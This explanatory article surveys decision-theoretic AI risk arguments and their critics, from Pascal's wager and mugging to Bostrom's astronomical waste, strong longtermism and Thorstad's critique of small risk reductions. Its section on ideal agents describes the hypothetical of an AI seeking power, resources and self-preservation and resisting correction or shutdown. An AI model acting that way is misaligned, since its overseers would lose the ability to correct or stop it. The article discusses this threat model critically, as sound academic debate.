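# Decision-theoretic constructions in AI risk arguments, and their critics

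## Which AI risk arguments use decision theory, and how

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Since the early 2000s, it has appeared in arguments about artificial intelligence. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some arguments for that view, or for acting on it, rely on ideas from decision theory, such as multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous stake or modelling an agent as pursuing its goal with perfect consistency. Other arguments for AI safety (research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) barely use decision theory. It helps to distinguish the two kinds because an objection can defeat one without affecting the other.

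### Expected utility

Most of the borrowing goes back to one quantity. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, if you do A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs over the outcomes, and U(o), the utility of o, measures how good that outcome is. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest total.

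The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

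If the outcomes keep their order but their values change to 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Leaving it is now the better choice, even though the walker ranks the outcomes as before. This matters for AI because two people can agree that extinction would be worse than a delay to a useful technology without settling which policy is better. That also depends on how much worse extinction would be and how likely it is.

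Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, though it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four sources of trouble for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Arguments about AI often involve unbounded value and imprecise probabilities.

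### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left notes for an argument that you should believe in God even if you cannot prove that God exists. (For those unable to believe at will, he recommended acting like a believer until belief followed.) In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out, there are two options and two ways the world could be:

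| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | f₁ |
| Do not believe | f₂ | f₃ |

The three f's are ordinary finite numbers, for such things as the pleasures that a believer gives up. Their exact values turn out not to matter. Let p be your probability that God exists. Then:

EU(believe) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

EU(do not believe) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = a finite number

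The effect of the infinite reward is easiest to see by replacing it with a finite one, V. Suppose a believer gets V if God exists and loses one unit if God does not, while a non-believer gets zero either way. Belief then has the higher expected value only if p × V is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability that God exists. If p is one in a million, V must exceed 999,999, and a sceptic can reply that the reward is smaller or the probability lower. That reply fails when the reward is infinite, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. The exception is a probability of zero. By the usual convention ∞ × 0 = 0, so a strict atheist only compares f₁ with f₃, and nothing in the argument makes f₁ larger.

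The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that the same arithmetic gives infinite expected utility to acts other than believing. If someone tosses a coin and believes only if it lands heads, the expected utility is half of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinite. The same is true if they ignore Pascal and go for a hamburger, with some small chance of ending up a believer anyway. All these acts have the same expected utility, however much the chance of belief differs, so "maximise expected utility" gives no advice about which to choose. Later writers have proposed repairs that would rank a likelier infinite reward above a less likely one, but these are additions to the original argument.

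Most arguments about AI avoid this problem because their stakes, though huge, are finite. Halving the probability halves the expected value, so probability estimates matter again. But they may still matter little if the stakes are large enough. In Pascal's mugging, a finite version of the wager, a stranger promises a reward so vast that it outweighs the tiny probability of receiving it.

People applied the reasoning of Pascal's wager to technology well before they applied it to AI. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument that all recombinant DNA research should be banned because it might create a killer microbe. The ban would apply if that outcome had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under this rule any probability above zero justifies the ban, which in effect gives the microbe an infinitely negative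 value.

### What an invented case fixes in advance

In a decision theory thought experiment, the author generally stipulates the options, probabilities and payoffs so that the reader can judge one question of principle. Pascal's table, for example, has two rows and two columns because whoever draws it leaves the others out. In Newcomb's problem, you choose between boxes whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of your choice. The predictor's accuracy is given, so the reader never has to ask how anyone measured it.

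Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, give a respectable reason for using invented cases. They argue that such cases test beliefs, roughly as a randomised trial tests a drug, and a trial does not have to resemble ordinary clinical practice. The ticking bomb case, in which torture is the only way to save many innocent people, tests the belief that torture is wrong in every conceivable situation, and most people find on reflection that they do not hold that belief. Stoner and Swartwood consider it a gross abuse of the example to then treat torture as an option for real governments. The case stipulates that the prisoner has the information and that nothing else will work, which a real government cannot assume.

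The legal scholar Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, criticizes the method more strongly. She notes that the trolley problem and its relatives all involve known consequences, individual agents, identifiable victims close at hand, and a one-off decision. She argues that principles refined on such cases cannot help with socially useful conduct that poses some risk to people nobody can yet identify. Releasing a new AI system fits that description fairly well.

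For new technology, the most damaging stipulation is probably that the probabilities are known. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, contrasts a gambler at a roulette table, who can calculate every chance, with an explorer entering a jungle that no human has visited. The explorer knows of tigers and snakes but can only guess at the odds of an attack, and the jungle may also hold unknown dangerous species. Hansson argues that risk analysts treat decisions about technology like the gambler's, when these decisions are much more like the explorer's. He calls this the tuxedo syndrome.

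Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, had a similar worry. His theory extends expected utility to cases where the probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to use the theory outside a "small world", such as a casino, where the decision-maker can examine every contingency beforehand. Scientific research is not a small world. Binmore keeps the theory as a modelling tool and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide everything.

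Thought experiments can still be useful in arguments about AI, because a single invented case can refute a principle that is supposed to hold everywhere, including a principle of decision theory. But they cannot supply the probability that a particular system will cause a particular harm, and some of the arguments below need that probability.

### Four kinds of argument

The table sorts arguments about AI risk by what they rely on. Writers often combine these arguments, so each row covers a line of reasoning rather than a writer.

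| Kind of argument | What it rests on | What it would lose if that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vast future | A small reduction in risk, multiplied by the value of an enormous future | The claim that even a tiny reduction outweighs almost any other good |
| Ideal agents | AI systems that consistently maximise a goal | The general prediction that advanced AI will seek power and resist correction |
| Prediction without contact | Agents that predict or bargain with one another although they never interact | Nearly everything |
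| Ordinary evidence | What AI systems do, and harm to people alive now | Nothing, if the other three failed; it stands or falls with the evidence |

**Vast future.** The philosopher Leben, in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*, published in 2020, gives a version that follows Pascal closely. If an event has a plausible likelihood of infinite loss, its risk outweighs any finite benefit. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss, and it is plausible. Therefore the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The word "plausible" is a departure from Pascal, for whom any positive chance would do. Leben wants a threshold that could keep out cases like the 2008 lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, in which a German chemist alleged that the machine might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. (Leben goes on to reject the conclusion about AI, because humanity might also die out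 for want of AI.)

More often the stakes are finite, and the argument multiplies a small change in the probability of extinction by the value of all possible future lives. If you do not count people who do not exist yet, or you cap how much value any outcome can have, the product shrinks, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The argument then no longer supports preferring a tiny reduction in extinction risk to a large and certain good today. But extinction would also kill everyone alive, so a sizeable risk of it is still serious on any ordinary way of counting.

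**Ideal agents.** *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. People find it hard to specify what they want from an AI, much as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Whatever the AI's final goal, it will be helped by surviving, gaining resources, improving its cognitive abilities and keeping that goal unchanged. The claim that agents with very different goals would therefore seek the same means is called instrumental convergence. An AI that could improve itself might then pass human intelligence quickly. When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to switch it off or correct it, the AI resists, and they would probably lose to a system far more capable than they are.

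The steps about survival and resistance depend most on the assumption that an agent pursues its goal in all circumstances. Some writers support this assumption with coherence theorems, which show that an agent must act as if maximising expected utility or else violate some stated condition. If the assumption does not hold for the systems that companies build, self-preservation has to be checked for in each system rather than assumed. The Midas problem remains, since a badly specified instruction can do damage even when the system carrying it out is not an ideal agent.

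Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects to the same step. In an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he observes that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet it would be silly to predict open windows on that basis. He thinks showing that most conceivable goals would make an AI dangerous has the same weakness, unless one also looks at how developers arrive at a design. His objection is to how people argue for the danger, and it doesn't show that the danger is absent.

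Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which judges an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced it. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, the driving intuition is that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it turns out well for the agent, even where orthodox theory condemns the individual choice. Similar ideas underlie acausal trade, in which agents that cannot interact cooperate by each acting on a model of how the other decides. If the theory fails, an argument that an AI will make such bargains, or threats of the same kind, loses most of its support, because the theory was the reason to expect them. By contrast, developers who predict a system's behaviour by running copies of it in tests rely on measurement, so their predictions don't depend on which decision theory is correct.

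Some AI risk arguments rely on **ordinary evidence** and the kind of reasoning people already use for drugs, bridges and reactors. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second route to disaster, through accidents and misuse, and stress that it makes different assumptions about what AI can do than the story about runaway goals does. Their clearest example is from 2022, when Urbina and colleagues used an AI system designed to find therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than known ones. Turning a candidate molecule into a weapon would take further work, but the finding is still relevant to how such systems should be handled. Its relevance doesn't depend on superintelligence, an AI that maximises a single goal, or a sum over future generations.

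Several critics of the existential risk debate also argue from evidence of this kind. AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch want attention on the harms that AI systems already cause, such as amplified misinformation, biased outputs and the erosion of privacy. They disagree with Bostrom about priorities, but they too are arguing for making AI safer. Loose vocabulary makes some of this common ground harder to see. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. A reader who has heard a good argument against the risk of extinction can easily assume that it also rules out a chemical attack.

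Reasoning from ordinary evidence can still involve probabilities. Hansson gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each run a 0.1% risk of death on an operation, so the expected number of deaths is 0.2, which is an uncontroversial use of expected value. Where frequencies are missing, there are other ways to be careful. Hansson argues in *From the casino to the jungle* (2009) that safety factors and multiple barriers manage uncertainty better than probabilistic analysis alone.

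So the argument from ordinary evidence needs none of the other three, and refuting a wager does not refute every case for AI safety. Nor does a well-documented case of misuse support a bargain between agents that never meet. The arguments in the other rows can also be accepted or rejected separately. Garfinkel thinks the classic arguments rely on fuzzy concepts and toy examples, yet he supports the growth of AI safety as a field. His reasons concern the long-term future, so his position is closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

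Documented harms and plausible near-term dangers can justify testing, regulation and a good deal of research money, but they do not obviously show that AI should come before every other cause. Garfinkel was unwilling to press that stronger claim on people already doing good work elsewhere. Those who do press it usually appeal to the size of the future.

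## Small reductions in risk multiplied by an enormous future

The philosopher Derek Parfit appealed to the size of the future in 1984, when he argued that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent the rest of human history. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put numbers on the future in a short paper about what humanity loses by being slow to settle other star systems. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so each year of delay costs the lives that this energy could have supported. He calls that loss astronomical waste. (Many writers now use the phrase for what humanity would lose if it never settled space at all, according to the reference entry *astronomical waste*.)

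### Bostrom's figures

The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom takes one estimate that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Together, the stars could then power simulations of 10³⁸ people at once. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also considers ten billion biological humans around each star. That would make 10²³ people in all, and every second of delay would then mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

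Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for speed. A delay loses a tiny fraction of the future's value, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A simple calculation gives a figure of this size. Suppose the settled future would last T years and be equally good throughout. A delay of d years loses d/T of its value, and one extra percentage point in the chance of survival gains 1/100 of it. The two are equal when d = T/100. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if T is one billion, d is 10 million.

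The population figures cancel out of that comparison, since they multiply both sides. (Someone who cares only about people alive today would strike a different balance, because those people may die waiting.) Population matters once the comparison is with something outside the far future, such as saving lives now. Bostrom makes that comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), using these lower bounds:

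| What the future contains | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans throughout the accessible universe | 10³⁴ years of life |
| Minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives |

Even with the smallest figure, 10¹⁶ lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. For the largest figure, 10⁵² lives, Bostrom assumes only a 1% chance that it is right and values a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs actually give 0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. An error of this size doesn't change his conclusion, which may be a reason to be uneasy about using such large numbers.

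The argument, then, has this form:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the future will contain an enormous number of good lives, N.
2. The value of those lives adds up, and it does not matter when people live them.
3. Some action available now would raise the probability of reaching that future by x.
4. So the action is worth x × N lives in expectation, which can exceed any ordinary good even when x is tiny.

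These steps are not specific to AI, but AI enters at two of them. It enters at step 1 because most of the lives in Bostrom's largest figure belong to minds running on computers, and at step 3 because he counts machine intelligence among the technologies likely to pose the largest risks. Someone can reject step 2 without disputing any forecast. The philosopher Beckstead notes in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that the answer depends heavily on whether it matters that future people exist, and on whether extra periods of flourishing add less and less value.

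Bostrom turns the conclusion into a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He says it isn't an absolute principle, and in a note he sets aside unresolved problems about extremely small chances. Maxipok works best if futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, disputes this, arguing that people can also improve the long-term future without changing the risk of catastrophe.

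### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the more general view that what matters most about our present actions is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after the next hundred years or so. More precisely, they claim that in our most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

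As a benchmark for the near future they take bednets that protect people from malaria. These save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For the far future they borrow six estimates of the number of lives to come:

| Where people live | Without digital minds | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The AI estimates in this calculation, shown in the right-hand column, are of how many lives the future could hold if AI systems can be conscious, not of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill address the likelihood of artificial superintelligence separately, when they discuss ways to influence which lasting state civilisation ends up in if it does not go extinct.

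On the smallest estimate of future lives, 10¹⁴, a billion dollars spent on reducing extinction risk would match the same sum spent on bednets if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 400 million. It's hard to show that a given project achieves this, but also hard to be confident that no project does. Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't require a typical future to contain even 10¹⁴ lives, because the expected number of lives is an average dominated by the largest scenarios. A 50% chance of no future people only halves this average, but a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it.

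In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad quotes an estimate that asteroid detection in the 1980s and 1990s cost fourteen cents for each life it saved in expectation. He doubts it is obvious that we should refuse to save lives at that price. He thinks some ethical objections might succeed even against such numbers, but many would be stronger if critics also challenged the arithmetic.

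### What one century's safety is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants that future people count fully, that their welfare adds up, and that we should maximise expected value. He objects to the size of the future used in the calculation. Multiplying a reduction in risk by the whole future assumes that humanity, having escaped a catastrophe this century, will also escape all later ones.

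He starts from a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the world is:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

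Now suppose that someone can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century itself, worth v, and then faces a future exactly like the one it faced before, worth v(1 − r)/r. So the value of surviving is:

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The action raises the chance of surviving by fr. Its value is therefore:

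fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. When the risk is higher, a given fractional cut lowers the chance of extinction this century by more, but the future it protects is shorter in the same proportion. With r = 20% and f = 10%, the action reduces risk from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth v/0.2 = 5v, so the action is worth 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v, or a tenth of the value of a century of human life. Eliminating the century's risk would be worth only v.

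A tenth of a century for the whole human population is still equivalent to a billion lives, if a century contains ten billion, and a project that achieved such a cut would be worth almost any amount of money. The claim about tiny reductions, however, becomes much weaker. With Bostrom's figure of a billion people on Earth and a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Reducing its risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 50 lives, compared with a hundred million in the original calculation.

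In this model, a higher level of existential risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, contrary to what people who think the risk is high might have expected. The value of a fractional cut stays the same, and the value of a cut of fixed size falls. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, whereas going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. Suppose someone could cut the risk by 10% in every future century, which is far more than any institution founded today could promise. At a starting risk of 20%, this reduction is worth five-ninths of v. A 90% reduction in every century is worth 45v.

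Assuming that value grows over time raises the stakes more. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20%. The cut is worth 4.5v if value grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions. At a constant risk of 0.2%, the three figures are 50v, 49,950v and about 75 million v. So someone who expects fast growth can still argue that the stakes are enormous, but mainly by being more optimistic about risk.

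Exponential growth poses a problem for Thorstad. With a 20% risk per century, the sum becomes infinite if value grows by at least 25% per century, or only about 0.2% a year. He replies that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and well-being does not rise in proportion to wealth. His example uses nearly ten times the growth rate needed to make the sum infinite, but his reply seems right because a finite region of space cannot support exponential growth forever at any rate.

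### What the large totals leave out

Bostrom's calculation is valid if x is a change in the probability of surviving the entire billion years, but Thorstad points out that surviving that long requires a very low risk per century. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries at a constant risk, that risk must be at most about 1.8 in a million per century (he prints 1.6, which is slightly too low). This is about a hundred-thousandth of a present risk of 15 to 20%. A seemingly minute reduction in total risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk of each century, including centuries that nobody alive can influence.

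Reducing one risk is also less valuable when others remain. Thorstad reworks a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable model, each year of life saved costs between $0.125 and $5. When he includes a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme affects only the present century, the cost becomes $250 to $1,000, against roughly $100 for the best global health work. Likewise, if engineered pandemics or nuclear war would soon destroy humanity anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe saves only the time in between.

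Bostrom, like Greaves and MacAskill, mostly asks how many lives a region could support, but people with plenty of food and space may still choose to have few children. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which is far below 10¹⁶. Projections over such long periods are uncertain, and Thorstad leaves digital minds out of this part of his argument. The number of digital minds would depend on how many their makers choose to build and run, so human birth rates are a poor guide to it.

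Even a generous model of space settlement is sensitive to such assumptions. Thorstad examines one by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction is better than spending it on global health if the risk of extinction stays below about 1.34% per century. When Thorstad allows each colony a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, the threshold falls to about 0.145%.

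### If the danger passes

The most promising way to restore an enormous value to small reductions in risk is to drop the assumption that risk is constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, whose name goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v, instead of 5v. The same cut from 20% to 18% is worth 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v, two thousand times more than before. If the perilous period lasts for several centuries, humanity also has to survive the rest of them, so the value falls:

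| Risk per century afterwards | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The figures for two or more perilous centuries are Thorstad's, and the column for one follows from his formula. The danger has to end soon, and the safety afterwards has to be extreme. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance all year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

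If the danger lasts only one century, doubling this century's risk doubles the value of cutting that risk by 10%, because the higher risk doesn't reduce the future people can expect if they survive this century. Someone can therefore consistently believe both that AI is very dangerous and that preventing an AI catastrophe has astronomical value, but only if they have a reason to expect later centuries to be much safer.

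### Reasons to expect a fall

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail, and tries to quantify one kind of wisdom, greater international unity. A country with 5% of the world's people that began to act for all of them would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. In the example above, risk falls from 20% to 0.01%, a factor of 2,000. The comparison is rough, because more motivation need not reduce risk in exact proportion, but it suggests that ordinary political progress would not be enough.

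Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that worry Ord most, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also send one towards it. The result also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay.

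Settling space would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to control everything on Earth. Distance might protect people scattered over many light years, but settlement on that scale is millennia away, and the table shows that a fall in risk is worth little if it comes so late.

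The argument most relevant to AI safety is that aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend, or what is good for them) would end the danger. Bostrom expects that a technologically mature civilisation would have superintelligent advice, so it could foresee and plan against dangers better than we can, and that it would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. Such AI could also arrive soon enough to make the perilous period short. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote, because assessing it would involve too many conceptual and empirical questions about AI. That is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves Thorstad without an answer to the argument that many people worried about AI would rely on.

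The claim is still demanding. At a risk of 0.01% per century, the average wait for a catastrophe is a million years, and recorded history covers about five thousand. Alignment alone would not keep the risk that low, because AI systems that faithfully served rival governments could help them fight a war. The AI, or whoever directs it, would also need the power to stop everyone else from doing something catastrophic, and would have to use that power well for an extraordinarily long time. Thorstad's footnote mentions a single entity in control of civilisation. Bostrom himself warns that a stable global regime could permanently block technological progress, which he also counts as an existential catastrophe. An arrangement strong enough to prevent extinction could therefore ruin the future in another way.

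Much also depends on whether dangerous inventions run out. Thorstad notes that if new technology makes the present dangerous, far more powerful technology might make the future worse. Bostrom thinks the danger declines once a civilisation has discovered most of what there is to discover. Nobody has good evidence about which view is right. Foresight would help with some dangerous inventions, but as Bostrom concedes, it is no use when no effective defence exists.

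### How confident the critic has to be

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. A lower background risk makes removing a particular danger of fixed size more valuable. But in the simple model it does not raise the maximum value of reducing this century's risk, because eliminating that risk entirely is worth v whether it is 20% or 1%.

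The other point is stronger. The reply quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If so, we shouldn't calculate as though we knew that risk will stay constant. Suppose you give the constant 20% risk a probability of 99%, and give only 1% to a fall to 0.01% after this century. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth:

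0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v ≈ 2.1v

That is about twenty times the answer from the simple model, and around 95% of it comes from the hypothesis you consider very unlikely. If the later risk were 0.001% instead, the total would rise to about 20v. To keep the value low, Thorstad would therefore have to show that the arguments for a time of perils deserve almost no credence, not just that they are weak. His objections do not show this.

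This reply also creates a problem for the defender. Most of the value now depends on a small probability of a very long and safe future that nobody can rule out. One can always imagine a longer and safer future and give it a smaller probability. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour takes Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to that extreme by imagining a stranger in a pub who uses them to persuade an expected utility maximiser to buy him a pint.

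## The objection that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging

The stranger in Balfour's pub is based on one Yudkowsky invented in 2007. In *Pascal's Mugging*, someone demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far larger than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of powers of three that is 7.6 trillion layers high, and the mugger uses four.

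### How the mugging works

The threat is almost certainly empty, but an expected utility maximiser still has to estimate the probability that it is real. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that sets a hypothesis's starting probability by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the probability, so a hundred extra bits divide it by about 10³⁰. But a very short program can describe a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, so adding a few symbols can make the number of victims unimaginably larger while lowering the probability relatively little.

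More generally, let p(N) be the probability that the mugger will kill N people unless you pay. Paying then saves p(N) × N lives in expectation. If p(N) is 1/N², this product shrinks as N grows, and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. But if p(N) is 1/√N, paying a mugger who threatens a trillion people saves a million lives in expectation, and a bigger threat makes that number larger. Whenever the probability falls more slowly than N rises, the mugger can justify any price by naming a large enough N.

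Yudkowsky had no intention of paying the mugger, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. He was worried about an AI built to follow this calculation. A person can dismiss the mugger's claim as absurd, but a program that chooses by expected utility has no separate sense of the absurd unless its designers add one. He considered penalising hypotheses that require huge amounts of computation, but this would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less computation than real galaxies do. He left the problem open.

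*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the case into a dialogue between a mugger and Pascal, who in this version measures utility in happy days of life. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in exchange for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that he would get back ten times the money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that he is much less likely to see a sum that large. This is a good defence because his confidence falls as the promise grows.

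He then gives the defence up. The mugger claims magical powers, and Pascal puts the probability that he has them, and will use them to keep any promise however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra ones, so the expected gain is:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

In Bostrom's story, Pascal hands over his wallet. His mistake, if he made one, was to assign the same probability to every promise, however large. Yudkowsky later objected that the payoff in Bostrom's story is too small to show the real problem, since he would give a stranger making such a promise less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of keeping it. A probability that low would not offset a payoff like 3↑↑↑↑3.

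Balfour dispenses with magic. His mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery behind the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the brewery story one in a million if the plague is real. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying a pint saves 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives in expectation. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, which is 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000. (Balfour prints 200.)

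The objection is stronger than the mugger admits. Thorstad's model gives five billion lives rather than 10¹⁶, which makes the pint worth five millionths of a life, or about two and a half hours. Paying £2 for that may still be worthwhile, but it would not be heroic.

After getting his drink, Balfour's mugger further argues that every action has some minute chance of affecting whether humanity survives. For example, driving to one shop instead of another might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal's descendant replies that someone could tell an equally silly story about the other shop. The mugger answers that the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so many lives at stake, the slightest difference determines where to buy groceries.

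### The charge against AI safety

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, compares AI safety arguments to a Pascal's mugging. In his version, an alien with a broken spaceship asks for $20 and promises to come back with $1 bazillion worth of resources. A planet of people who believed such stories would soon give everything to con artists, so Cohen recommends asking for evidence that the visitor is an alien. He calls it "rank speculation" to claim that AI will inevitably bring armageddon or that work on AI can only hasten it. He thinks it just as plausible that AI will bring utopia, or that safety research could delay disaster for decades or centuries.

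The comparison only partly fits. Someone who thinks armageddon is inevitable is not asking anyone to act on a tiny probability. Cohen mainly objects that nobody has the evidence to support the probability, and this objection would apply equally to a claimed figure of 1% or 99%. He still approves of researchers who build AI with a strong focus on safety, because they also help with smaller problems that exist today.

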